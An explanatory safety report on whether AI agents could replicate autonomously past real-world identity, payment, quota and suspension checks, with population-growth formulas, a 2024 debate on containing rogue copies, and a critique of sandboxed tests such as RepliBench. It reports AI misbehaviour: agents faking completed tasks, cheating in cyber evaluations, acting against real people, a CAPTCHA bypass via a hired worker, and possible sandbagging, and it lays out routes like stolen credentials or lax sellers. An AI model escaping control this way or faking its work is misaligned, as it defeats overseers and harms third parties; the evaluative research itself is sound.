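# Sandboxed AI replication tests and the real-world checks on identity and payment

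## What an AI agent needs to keep itself running, and the checks it meets

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can act over many steps. Autonomous replication means that an agent makes running copies of itself and obtains the resources to keep them running, without human help. Whether or not today's agents would try this, governments test for the ability because a population of such copies could be hard to switch off. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench* in April 2025 to measure the skills involved. AISI says the possible harm ranges from a persistent spam bot to costly cyberattacks.

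Tests of this kind usually take place in a sandbox, a closed environment from which the agent's actions cannot reach anyone outside. Where the agent would need a cloud company or a bank, the evaluators build a simulated service. Real providers have defences that a simulated service may lack. These defences are called friction, a general term for any check, separate from the agent's own ability, that slows, charges for or blocks its access to accounts, money or computers.

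### The chain of needs

A single agent needs a model and a computer large enough to run it. Unless someone else supplies the computer, the agent also needs money and an account with a company that rents out computers. It then has to keep all of these as the bills recur, even though other people have reasons to cut it off.

AISI divides the chain slightly differently, into four abilities: obtaining the model, installing it on new machines, obtaining money or computing power, and persistence, which covers both keeping the machines and staying out of human control. The account should be a separate link because having money doesn't guarantee having an account, or the reverse. An agent with plenty of cryptocurrency still can't rent a server from a conventional cloud company without an account there, and an agent that has an account but no income will lose it when the bill is due.

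For a population of copies to sustain itself, the copies together must earn enough to cover their running costs and replace those that get shut down. Each replacement may have to repeat the process from the sign-up page.

### Copying the weights, or only the instructions

"Copy" can mean two things here, and they differ enormously in size. A weights-carrying agent copies its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with that file can run the model without asking its developer. A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills about a terabyte. Uploading it over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second would take more than nine days, and the receiving computer would need several data-centre GPUs (the processors that run large models) just to hold it in memory. If the weights are a company's secret, the agent must also get them past that company's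 security. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, so the main difficulty there is getting a computer that can run it.

A scaffold-only copy leaves the model where it is. The agent moves only the scaffold, which is the program that gives a model tools, memory and instructions, along with a few text files. It then pays a company for access to a hosted model. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, examines OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that spread quickly in early 2026. The files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, roughly one twenty-millionth of the terabyte, and anyone can download the rest. The agent can run on almost any small server.

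The weights-carrying agent has to satisfy whoever rents out GPUs and whoever moves its money. The scaffold-only agent can rent a far cheaper machine, but it also has to satisfy the model company, which handles every step of its thinking and can close its account. According to the essay, model companies probably could not stop such agents for long, because an agent can switch to another provider and open-weight models good enough for the job will become more common. The company renting out the server may notice nothing odd, because the agent looks like any other web application that calls a language model.

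### An ordinary purchase, check by check

To open an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account, new customers provide an email address, contact details, a payment method and a phone number, in that order, and then sometimes solve a puzzle. Activation typically takes minutes but can take 24 hours. Other hosts vary the order and add other steps.

The email check is the weakest. Hetzner, a German hosting company, sends a link that the customer has to click, which catches mistyped addresses and careless mass registration. A customer who fails has to do little more than try again. But a poor choice of address can still count against the customer later. Hetzner's *Fraud prevention FAQ* (2024, revised July 2026) discourages free email addresses and VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from, because they make it harder to verify an identity and judge the risk of fraud.

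The customer must next provide a payment card. AWS places a small hold on it for three to five days, and the billing address has to match the one on file at the customer's bank. Google Cloud also places a hold, of at most one dollar, which it says is to verify the customer's identity and reduce fraud. The bank that issued the card approves or declines the hold. Because a bank normally identifies a person before issuing a card, the cloud company gets some assurance about identity even if it never asks for a passport. If the card fails, the sign-up stops until the customer resolves the problem with the bank or finds another card.

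The hold is one of many payment fraud controls. Banks, card networks and merchants also use scoring, limits, reversals and freezes to stop illegitimate payments, usually those made by a person with someone else's card. These controls still apply after sign-up, so a payment that goes through can be disputed weeks later.

The phone check ties the account to a number at which someone can receive a text or an automated call. A customer who never gets the code has to open a support case with AWS and confirm the account details. AWS may also show a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to let humans through and keep programs out. It is the only check in this part of the process meant to stop programs specifically, and failing it is a small setback. If a CAPTCHA fails at sign-in, AWS suggests waiting 15 minutes and trying again, then contacting customer service. In both cases, a customer who can't get past the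 automated check ends up dealing with a support agent, who may ask for an explanation.

Hosts score new orders for risk even after an account is activated. Hetzner checks whether the number and value of the products seem plausible for a first-time customer. It may hold or reject expensive or very large first orders, and it recommends starting with a cheap server. A rejected customer can write in to contest the decision. The rule has nothing to do with AI, but an agent carrying its own weights would look like a stranger who wants a lot of hardware at once.

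Quotas are a bigger obstacle for the same agent. A quota caps how much of each type of machine an account may run, and AWS counts it in vCPUs, or virtual processor cores. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists a default of 5 vCPUs for standard machines and 0 for the GPU families. One machine with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, roughly what a terabyte of weights needs, takes 192 vCPUs, according to AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*. Under these defaults, a new customer with a valid card and plenty of money would still need a quota increase to start one, but five standard vCPUs are ample for a scaffold-only copy.

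Companies set quotas mainly to manage capacity. Google Cloud says its quotas protect other users from unforeseen spikes in demand. Customers can request higher quotas, and AWS requires a separate request for each region and a description of the intended use. According to a reply in *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, a thread on Google's developer forum, automated systems decide most requests, partly on how long the customer has used the service, and Google keeps the full criteria secret so that nobody can game them. Some requests go to human reviewers. A refusal mainly causes delay, since quotas may grow as an account builds up a history of use. Google's free trial gives new customers $300 of credit for 90 days, but it requires a card or other payment method, and trial accounts cannot add GPUs or request a higher quota.

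Some customers also have to pass a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which the provider verifies that they are a real, identified person or company. Hosts often outsource this work to a specialist. Hetzner uses the Lithuanian firm iDenfy. The Paypers' *Hetzner teams up with iDenfy to optimise identity verification at onboarding* describes how iDenfy compares a government ID with a selfie, tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, and passes irregular cases to human specialists. iDenfy reports 99.8% accuracy, but that figure doesn't show how many good forgeries went unnoticed. The check is meant to keep out people who would use the servers for malware, phishing or payment fraud. Even one such customer can harm the host by getting its internet addresses put on blocklists, which can disrupt service for everyone else.

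The hosting company Hetzner accepts a prepayment from the customer's own credit card in place of an ID, although The Paypers calls identity verification a regulatory requirement across the hosting sector. Netcup, another host, also accepts such a prepayment and gives customers 14 days to complete the check, according to its *Identity verification*.

A scaffold-only agent may instead face know-your-customer (KYC) checks at the model company. In 2025 Singh reported in the *Business Standard* that OpenAI was considering requiring government ID from organisations that wanted certain advanced models, and that each ID would verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI now treats verification as only one part of eligibility, and some products also need separate approval. A limit per ID would make it harder for an agent's copies to verify separately. They could share one verified account, but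 then one ban would stop them all. An organisation may also be unable to retry a failed check, as ryanlldridge, a customer on OpenAI's forum, found after sending a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical ID.

Once the machine is running, the cloud provider monitors it for abuse. Google Cloud has a dedicated team of engineers and security experts for this, and lists leaked passwords and keys, cryptocurrency mining, malware and phishing as triggers for a warning. These are all kinds of conduct or signs of a break-in, so an agent that just runs a language model and pays for it would not match any of them. How visible an agent is to this monitoring will depend heavily on how it earns its money, since scams are far easier to detect than freelance programming.

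Suspension, or an account ban, is the last check and the one with the most serious consequences. Under Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, workloads stop, users lose access, and Google marks the project for deletion after nine months. If Google suspends a billing account for suspected fraud, everything attached to that account stops, and the owner may have to submit documents to restore it. In serious cases Google disables the person's whole Google account, including email, which could cut off the address they use for accounts elsewhere. Owners can appeal through a form with questions about what caused the problem and whether it was intentional. Legitimate customers are sometimes suspended too. In *Project Suspended for "Hijacked Resources"*, a post on Google's developer forum, a business describes losing a live service without warning and waiting for an answer to its appeal.

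### Buying, taking and being given

All of this assumes that the agent buys its computing power, but it could also steal it by breaking into someone's machine or using stolen credentials. The owner has already passed the sign-up checks, so the intruder avoids both those checks and the bill. Criminals already do this to mine cryptocurrency, and Google Cloud notes that a compromise, such as a leaked credential, usually comes before the mining it detects. Monitoring and suspension still apply, and the victim has a reason to look for the intrusion because Google holds customers responsible for charges that result from poor security.

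An agent could also get what it needs from a human sponsor, a person or company that knowingly lends it identity, money or accounts. An unsponsored agent is one that no human knowingly supports. *Personality self-replicators* gives a harmless example of sponsorship, in which a user named Alice tells her OpenClaw agent to copy itself to a cloud server, and it does so overnight with her credentials. The agent passes every check along the way because Alice is correctly identified and able to pay. If she had asked for one copy and the agent had made ten, the other nine would be neither clearly sponsored nor clearly unsponsored, and the cloud company would have no way to distinguish them from the copy she requested. The essay also mentions people who would like to release self-replicating agents on purpose, so sponsorship need not come from carelessness.

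### What a sandboxed result leaves open

AISI simulated outside services where it could, and it tested the parts of replication separately, never the whole sequence. According to AISI, models that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate on their own, but doing them all does not guarantee that a model could replicate from end to end. A failure in the sandbox is therefore more informative than a success, and failures have become less common. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that, by AISI's figures, success rates on its replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI added that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computing resources. AISI dates its published results to the third quarter of 2025, so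 they are more than a year old and newer models may well do better.

A sandboxed test may leave out the bank, the fraud team and the quota desk, so a pass may overstate what the agent could do in the real world. A simulated sign-up can include a phone code, but it is much harder to simulate a quota that depends on months of history or a suspension that arrives in the third week. A sandbox may also leave out help, such as a person like Alice, a leaked password or a seller who asks no questions, so an agent that fails a simulated identity check might never have to take one in the real world.

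## How retries and lost accounts decide whether a check delays or stops an agent

An agent can often retry a failed sign-up, and it can lose an account a week after getting one. The effect of a check therefore depends on how many attempts it takes to get an account and how long the account lasts. Simple formulas cover both. The worked examples use illustrative round numbers, not measurements.

### The price of trying again

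Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that attempts are independent, so that one failure doesn't change the odds of the next attempt. The chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an agent needs 1/p attempts on average and spends c/p. With a 5% chance of success at $10 an attempt, that comes to 20 attempts and $200.

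The number of attempts an agent needs varies widely around the average. About 64% of agents would have an account after 20 attempts, and 95% would have one after 59 attempts, or $590. Still, for an agent with a few hundred dollars, a check that rejects 95% of attempts is only an expense. The delay depends on how often the agent can try. At one attempt an hour the average wait is 20 hours, and at one a week it is nearly five months. A host could therefore delay agents much longer by spacing out repeat attempts, even if it got no better at recognising bad customers.

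Evaluators often report pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. An agent with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would have a pass@10 of about 40%. That figure assumes ten fresh starts, which a real provider may not allow.

### When every attempt fails for the same reason

The formula's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. If a host refuses GPU machines to all new customers, p is zero for each of them, and no number of attempts will succeed. The agent has to wait until it no longer counts as a new customer, or try another host.

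A single rejection doesn't reveal whether such a rule exists. The table compares three imaginary hosts that all reject 95% of first attempts.

| Attempts by the same agent | Every attempt is a fresh 5% chance | A rule always rejects half of agents; the rest have a 10% chance each time | A rule always rejects 95% of agents; the rest always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% | 5% |
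| 100 | 99% | 50% | 5% |

A test that gave each agent one attempt would show no difference between these hosts. When an agent keeps trying, one host only delays it, while another almost always stops it.

Failures can also make later attempts harder, for instance if the host records a declined card. If the odds halve after each rejection, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, an agent that never gives up has slightly less than a 10% chance of ever getting in. It might restore its odds by returning as an apparently new customer, but that probably takes far more resources than filling in a form again, and c in the formula should be the resources needed for that fresh start.

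### Several checks, several sellers

Sign-up usually involves more than one check, and the agent has to pass them all. If the checks are independent, their pass rates multiply, so an agent with a 50% chance of passing each of four checks has about a 6% chance of passing all four in a row. The number of tries it needs depends on where it has to resume after a failure. If it can repeat only the check it failed, it needs two tries per check on average, or eight in total. If any failure sends it back to the first check, the average rises to 30.

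Multiplying the pass rates underestimates the overall rate when the same applicants tend to pass every check. A real person's identity may satisfy the bank, the phone company and the host. In the extreme case, everyone who passes the first of the four checks also passes the other three, and the overall pass rate stays at 50%. This correlation makes both the agent's retries and the host's extra checks less useful.

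The agent needs only one host to accept it. If ten hosts decide independently and each accepts 5% of applicants, an agent that applies once to each has a 40% chance of getting a machine. If one of the ten is careless and accepts half of its applicants, the chance rises to 68%. Hosts that use the same verification company may reject the same applicants, which would lower these chances.

### Staying ahead of shutdowns

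For a population of copies, getting in is only half of the problem. Suppose the copies would double every T days if nobody shut any of them down. Each copy then produces a new one every T/ln 2 days on average, or about 1.44T, where ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2. (The figure is longer than T because new copies soon start copying too, and do part of the work of doubling.) If a copy lasts L days on average, it must leave more than one successor in that time for the population to grow. The condition is

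L > T/ln 2 ≈ 1.44T.

With T = 3 days, copies have to last more than about 4.3 days for the population to grow. It halves roughly every 37 days if they last four days and doubles every 22 days if they last five. Faster bans have less effect far above this threshold, where cutting L from 30 days to 10 only lengthens the doubling time from 3.5 days to 5.3.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, derive an equivalent condition from the mathematics of animal populations. In each round of attempts, a population of agents loses a fraction μ of its members, and each successful attempt adds κ new ones. When agents act independently, the population grows only if an attempt's chance of success exceeds μ/κ. For example, if a fifth of the agents disappear in each round and each success adds one agent, more than a fifth of attempts must succeed for the population to grow.

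An agent that makes one attempt a day, with a 5% chance of success each time, gets a new account every 20 days on average. If accounts are its only bottleneck, its copies must last more than 20 days for the population to grow. So even if a check only delays an agent that keeps retrying, it can stop the population from growing, provided bans come quickly enough.

To keep running after it loses accounts, an agent must also earn enough to replace them. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) supposes that a GPU costs $1 an hour and asks whether an AI could earn that much continuously. He argues that if it could, something like exponential growth would follow, though he expects the number of copies to level off eventually. But a copy that earns exactly $24 a day spends it all on the GPU and can't pay for its replacement. If a new account costs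 $200, a copy that lasts 20 days needs another $10 a day, and one that lasts five days needs another $40.

A commenter under Segerie's post doubted that an autonomous agent would have any surplus to spend. Companies would run similar agents under human control, and competition between them would push the price of AI services down to the cost of computing power. An autonomous agent selling the same services would also have to keep replacing banned accounts, with no margin to cover that extra cost. The argument is fairly convincing for legal work such as programming, but less so for fraud, where legitimate companies don't compete.

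All of these conditions concern averages, and a small population can die out by chance even when its expected size is growing. If copying and shutdowns happen at random and independently, a population that starts with one agent eventually dies out with probability T/(L ln 2). For T = 3, that is 87% when L = 5 and 43% when L = 10. Most escapes could therefore fail under checks that wouldn't contain the few that survive the early days. Copies that share an account or a payment method are even more likely to die out.

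A population can also persist below the threshold if new copies keep arriving from outside. With T = 3 and L = 4, one new arrival a day would sustain about 53 copies indefinitely. Cadotte (2026) proves in *Evolutionary AI Control* that if an authorised population keeps expanding and producing agents that break away, the expected number of unauthorised copies can grow without limit, even when each leaves fewer than one successor on average.

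Cadotte also gives an example of two lineages that each decline alone but grow together, because each raises the other's rate of reproduction. One might be good at earning money and the other at not losing accounts. These are theorems about idealised populations, so they show that such failures are possible but not how likely they are. Measuring T and L for one type of agent on its own might therefore not be enough.

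### Whether a larger population is safer or more exposed

So far p and L have not depended on the number of copies. Crawley and Tanaka's main result concerns agents that work together to get access, so larger groups succeed more often. In one of their examples, joint attempts by 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, but the population needs a 20% success rate to replace its losses. Each doubling of the group cuts the remaining chance of failure by only about 2.4%. Even so, a group of more than about 463 agents would grow, while a smaller one would shrink, so an evaluator who tested 16 agents would see only decline.

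The threshold depends on each agent's risk of shutdown staying the same as the group grows. Crawley and Tanaka note that larger populations may be easier to detect. If losses rise with size faster than successes do, a small population can survive, but a large one shrinks back to a ceiling. They also model access mainly as hacking, where pooled discoveries plausibly help, but a thousand agents are no better than one at passing a rule that rejects all new customers. They present the work as a toy model and don't claim to know whether any existing population is near a threshold.

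### The 2024 debate about renting computers

Commenters on Segerie's May 2024 post on the AI Alignment Forum were already disputing whether size helps or hurts. Segerie, who works at a French AI safety centre, argued that self-replicating AI could become like an endemic virus, too costly to eradicate. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, thought this threat was overrated for models of roughly human ability. He argued that such agents would have to live at the fringes of society and fend off constant attempts to shut them down, and that they would also have to fool law enforcement once they spent large amounts of money.

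Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the agents would have a vast supply of fairly skilled labour, which no human organisation has ever had. Ngo answered that more labour would make them easier to detect and shut down (*All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*). He thought that if the agents got their money from crime and bought computing power legitimately, the crime would be hard to stop but the purchases would be relatively easy to stop.

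Greenblatt thought locking down legitimate computing power could be quite difficult, because it would mean stopping people from buying or renting machines with eight H100s, then Nvidia's standard data-centre GPU. He guessed that a model's weights might take up 5 terabytes even after compression, so an agent would need eight to twelve of these machines, though ordinary data-centre connections between them might be enough. Another participant said they had rented three machines of this size the week before without any KYC check. This is one person's experience, and the seller may have accepted a valid payment as sufficient identification.

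Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, went further than Greenblatt. He pointed out that untracked GPUs are spread around the world, and that he could buy or rent them from many places with minimal identity checks. He thought that agents with money and some human help would be very hard to keep away from all of these GPUs. They might also survive a crackdown by splitting into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, so that discovering one wouldn't expose the rest. But Wijk agreed that the world could limit the scale of such agents and shut them out of most of the GPU supply. He claimed only that eradicating them completely might be difficult.

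Ngo and Greenblatt disagree mainly about p in the formulas, the chance that an attempt to rent a large machine succeeds, and about whether refusals are correlated across sellers. Ngo is right if governments or the industry can get nearly every seller to apply the same effective rule, because an agent refused by one seller then gains nothing by trying another. Greenblatt and Wijk are right if many sellers keep setting their own rules, since the agent needs only the most careless one. The cost of attempts matters less to their disagreement, because Ngo accepts that an agent could get the money through crime.

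Ngo's remark about labour concerns L, and he and Wijk disagree less here than it seems. If L falls as the population of agents grows, the population reaches a limit. That fits both Ngo's view that it couldn't become large and Wijk's view that the last few agents would be hard to find. Wijk's cells would keep L high by preventing correlated losses.

Wijk and Ngo also had different circumstances in mind, as Wijk started from the situation at the time, when sellers were lax, and Ngo asked what a determined response could achieve. Segerie questioned whether such a response would come, since rules against harmful agents would also burden useful ones, and whether KYC checks on providers would be enough if it did. Another commenter estimated a roughly 60% chance that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs. The Rogue Replication Timeline, a fictional offshoot of the *AI 2027* scenario, is pessimistic.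 In it, governments impose strict KYC rules on cloud companies, but many rogue AIs get around them, often with human help, and the rogue population reaches about a million by April 2027. That figure comes from the author's own forecasts.

In the longer term, Segerie worries that p and L would improve, because the copies best at avoiding shutdown would leave the most successors. It is unclear how strong this effect would be. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* examines the related question of whether uncooperative AI systems would spread better than cooperative ones. Its central estimate gives neither an advantage, with wide ranges in both directions. The survival times of criminal networks offer some real-world evidence about L, although people run those networks and can rebuild them after a loss.

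## Controlled tests that simulate cloud sign-up, payment and human contact

Evaluators have tested parts of the replication chain since 2023. Most of their tests measure how well an agent works at a command line, and few include anything like a sign-up page, a payment or an identity check. The tests therefore give only indirect evidence about p, an agent's chance of getting an account from a real provider, and L, how long the account would last.

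### Twelve tasks in 2023

In 2023 the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, then called ARC Evals and now METR, gave 12 tasks to four AI agents. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, built three of the agents on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. They wanted to know how close such agents were to making money, buying computing power with it, installing themselves on new machines and changing course when a plan failed. One of the easiest tasks was to find a password in a filesystem. Harder ones included setting up an open-weight model on a rented server and getting a student's university login with a phishing email. (The student had agreed to take part.)

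The researchers did much of the surrounding work by hand, and for most tasks they gave the agent accounts they had already opened. The server task came with an AWS account, a phone-call task with a Twilio phone-service account, and the phishing task with an email account and a debit card. The researchers supplied these because the agents often failed to create accounts, even with email providers, and they didn't want every task to measure that failure.

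A human overseer watched each run and approved every action in the web browser. In the phishing task, the overseer intercepted the agent's emails and played the student. When a model refused on ethical grounds to continue, the overseer edited out the refusal, because the team was testing ability, not willingness. One phishing run needed ten of these edits, about 6% of the agent's actions.

The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In that phishing run, the agent researched a different person with the same name as the student and built an unconvincing copy of the university's login page. It then looked for a company to host the page and tried to sign up with two real ones. A security check put it off at the first, and at the second it kept clicking the wrong part of the page. In another run an agent ran into a CAPTCHA and the overseer ended the browsing session. The agent tried other approaches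 but never finished the task. (The same team also ran the test in which GPT-4 hired a gig worker to get past a CAPTCHA.)

These agents did meet real obstacles, but they were too weak for the obstacles to matter much. An agent that can't find the right button would fail even at a host with no fraud controls. The study also doesn't show what repeated attempts would have achieved, because it ran each agent only once on each task, for 48 runs in total, and the researchers removed most of the randomness from the models' output to make the results reproducible.

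Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the four agents were far from being able to replicate on their own, but did not extend that conclusion to the next generation. The released version of GPT-4 had already completed three more tasks than an earlier version, possibly because of extra training unrelated to replication.

### Copying onto machines that were already there

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two open-weight models could already replicate. They built agents on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in versions with about 70 billion parameters, and told them to replicate themselves on the local device. A trial counted as a success if a separate working copy was running at the end and no human had helped. The Llama agent succeeded in five of ten trials and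 the Qwen agent in nine. Neither agent refused in any trial. In one failed trial, the agent shut down the server running its own model.

Each model had only ten trials, so the true success rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is about 19% to 81% for Llama and about 55% to nearly 100% for Qwen. Even the lower bounds are well above zero, however, and the sample size is a less important objection than what the agents had to do.

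The team had first seen an agent copy itself between computers on a local network. For safety, the team ran the ten counted trials on a single isolated machine with eight data-centre GPUs, enough to run the original and the copy side by side. The weights, software and hardware were in place before the agent started. The agent had to work out which files it consisted of, copy them, and start two programs. It didn't have to earn money or buy computing power, both of which were part of ARC Evals' definition.

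A larger follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 systems, of which 11 replicated. The smallest successful model had 14 billion parameters, few enough to run on a personal computer. Success rates rose with size, from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. This time the agent had to copy itself to a separate target device, which the team simulated with containers on one server. The first milestone, "resource acquisition", only required the agent to log in to that device, to which it already had access.

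*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) argues that the rate of successful replication in such tests is a poor proxy for risk. Its evaluation gave more than 20 agents ordinary work under realistic pressure and measured how often and how excessively they replicated without control. This criticism concerns motive, since an agent that can copy itself when told to may never do so otherwise.

The other criticism, made by Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) in *SOCK*, is that existing experiments under-represent real constraints such as computing power and the money to pay for it. Yet their own benchmark also leaves out buying computing power, because they found financial access too complex to simulate. Its five tasks are actions such as starting a background process or copying a program into a neighbouring container, and eight models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task.

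The Fudan results are still useful for judging one step in replication, though they can't show how an agent would get a machine to run on. If a model from 2024 could copy and restart itself on a prepared machine, that step is unlikely to stop a current model.

### RepliBench and its identity check

AISI designed RepliBench to cover more of the steps in replication. The benchmark has 20 task families containing 65 individual tasks, although a figure caption in AISI's announcement gives 86. In one family, the agent signs up for an AWS account, with simulated email and text-message checks. The benchmark also tests whether an agent can persuade simulated people to give it money. For the identity check, the agent must produce a selfie and a matching photo of an invented ID that are good enough to fool what AISI calls a simple KYC system.

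AISI tested seven models in the first round, published in April 2025. The models were good at tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as navigating a cloud provider's website, choosing a suitably sized server and sending cryptocurrency. They had some success with the simulated people. All of them failed the identity check, often because the ID cards they produced were crude. AISI concluded that agents would face significant barriers in the traditional financial system without human help. It also expected scores on the identity check to improve substantially, because better image generators had come out since the test.

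AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the source for the rise from under 5% to over 60% mentioned earlier, which took place between early 2023 and the summer of 2025 on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The figures are average success rates over ten attempts at each task, a stricter measure than pass@10. AISI lists passing KYC checks among the skills RepliBench tests but gives no separate score for it, so the rise may or may not include progress on identity checks.

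AISI's blog posts up to 26 October 2026 included no newer results for RepliBench or the identity check. The blog's latest result for that check was from early 2025, when every model tested failed. Today's models would probably pass the same test, given AISI's own expectation and more than a year and a half of progress. But the test is a simple check of two photographs, which is much easier to pass than the live-camera test and human review that Hetzner buys from iDenfy.

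### What a score from ten attempts means at a sign-up page

The best model in the first round had a pass@10 above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine of the 20 when AISI counted only the hardest variants. These scores sound higher than they are. By the retry formula, an agent that succeeds in 7% of single attempts has a pass@10 of

1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 52%.

A model could therefore clear the 50% mark on a task that it fails 93% of the time. A family contains about three tasks on average, so a model might also get a similar score by always passing the easy ones and never passing the hard ones. The drop from 15 families to nine on the hardest variants suggests that this explains at least part of the result, but the published totals don't show how much.

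Whether pass@10 is a fair measure depends on the price of failure. If an agent types a wrong command while installing software, it can read the error message and try again seconds later, so ten attempts are realistic and perhaps too few. At a real sign-up page, a failed attempt may get the agent banned. Suppose that each failure brings a ban with probability b, and that a banned agent can't return. The chance of success within ten attempts is then

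p(1 − r^10)/(1 − r), where r = (1 − p)(1 − b).

An agent with a 7% chance of success on each attempt (p = 7%) has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts if the host never bans it. That chance falls to 26% if a fifth of failures lead to a ban, and to 13% if half do. If every failure leads to a ban, the chance is 7%, because the agent can't try again after failing. These ban rates (b) are illustrative, since hosts don't publish theirs. Still, the single-attempt rate is more informative than pass@10 for any check that takes earlier failures into account, and readers can't work out that rate if an evaluator reports only pass@10.

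The later 60% average is also ambiguous. The model might succeed on each task about 60% of the time, in which case it would almost never fail the same task ten times in a row. Or it might always pass some tasks and never pass the others, and then retries wouldn't help.

### Which real checks the tests include

The table compares the checks from the first section with their counterparts in the 2023 tasks and in RepliBench. "Present" means the agent could encounter the real check. "Static" means a stand-in that responds the same way however many times the agent tries. "Absent" means the evaluators' public description includes no such check. The Fudan trials would be "absent" in every row.

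| Real check | 2023 tasks | RepliBench |
|---|---|---|
| Email and phone confirmation | Present on live sites, but most tasks came with accounts | Static |
| Card hold and bank approval | Mostly absent; researchers supplied a debit card for one task | Static (simulated payment processor) |
| CAPTCHA | Present on live sites | Absent |
| Risk scoring of a new customer's orders | Mostly absent, because researchers supplied the accounts | Absent |
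| Quotas on large machines | Absent; researchers arranged the permissions | Absent |
| Identity check | Absent | Static (a selfie and an ID photo) |
| Abuse monitoring and suspension | Present on real AWS accounts, but the runs were short | Absent |
| People who may become suspicious | Static (a researcher played the target) | Static (simulated people) |

RepliBench simulates the start of the sign-up process, where the checks are easiest to copy, better than the earlier tests do. It simulates few, if any, of the later checks, which depend on how long someone has been a customer and what they have done. Those later checks would matter most to an agent carrying model weights.

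In its results from the third quarter of 2025, AISI reports that the best models did well at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep access to them. The installation tasks are fairly realistic, because a server in a sandbox runs the same software as a server outside. The tasks about money and accounts, where the models scored best, are the least realistic because the sandbox removes most of what makes them hard. These scores are therefore not good evidence that getting a server is the easy part.

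### Why evaluators use stand-ins

Some real-world checks are illegal to test. An evaluator who had an agent submit a forged ID to a real bank, or talk strangers out of their money, would probably be committing fraud, even for research. Kinniment and colleagues told the people overseeing their tests to stop a run if the agent was about to do anything illegal or unethical, or to deal with a person who hadn't consented.

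Tests on the live internet could also harm third parties. In July 2026, agents with open internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Such incidents give evaluators good reason to keep tests of money-making or account creation off the live internet.

Tests on live services are also hard to repeat under the same conditions. A host can change its fraud rules without notice, so a model that fails in March and a newer one that passes in June may not have faced the same check. A failed run may also distort the next one, for example if the host blocks the evaluator's address or card. Evaluators can reset a sandbox to its starting state, but this removes the consequences of failure from the test.

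An evaluator could ask a host for permission to test its defences, or ask it to build a copy of its fraud system. That would solve the legal problem, but the host would have to apply its normal procedures to the agent rather than give it a special research account. AISI lists end-to-end tests in realistic security environments as future work and says they are hard to build because real systems are complex.

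### Errors in both directions

A simulated service without a fraud team makes the test too easy and changes the timescale. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes an agent that built a simple breathing-exercise app and submitted it to Apple's real App Store. The agent's work took about 45 minutes, and Apple's decision took ten days. The agent needed human help five times, but only once because of its own weakness, when it couldn't find the login details it had been given. The other four times were due to Apple's rules, including a block on automated input during two-factor authentication, or to a software crash. A benchmark would either have removed these obstacles or counted them as failures of the agent.

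Simulated people can make an agent look more or less dangerous than it is. A real person may ask a friend for advice or report the conversation, and a simulated one probably won't, so a test may overstate the agent's success. But a real fraudster can write to thousands of people and needs only a few to pay, so a test with a handful of cautious characters could understate the danger.

Refusals make scores understate a model's ability. AISI found that some models skipped parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious, and some claimed to have finished a task without doing anything. Some noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue. ARC Evals edited refusals out of its runs in 2023, so its scores are closer to a measure of ability alone. Refusals offer real protection if the model also refuses outside the test, but they offer little against someone who runs an open-weight model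 because, as AISI notes, basic techniques can cheaply remove trained refusals.

Awareness of being tested is harder to correct for. In April 2026, AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reported that, despite countermeasures, an OpenClaw agent in one of AISI's sandboxes had identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent that can do this could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of earlier tests and found no model reasoning about sandbagging, though a few noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The search relied on what the models wrote, so it could have missed sandbagging they didn't mention.

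Awareness of being tested can also raise scores, because a model might deceive a fake bank more readily than a real one. In July 2026, AISI reported that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If models also cheat in replication tests, some may pass only because they found a flaw in the simulation.

The Trends Report acknowledges that its tests may underestimate what models can do, partly because AISI doesn't always build a custom scaffold or use as much computing power as it could. AISI found in 2026 that agents can solve harder tasks when evaluators raise the caps on computing power.

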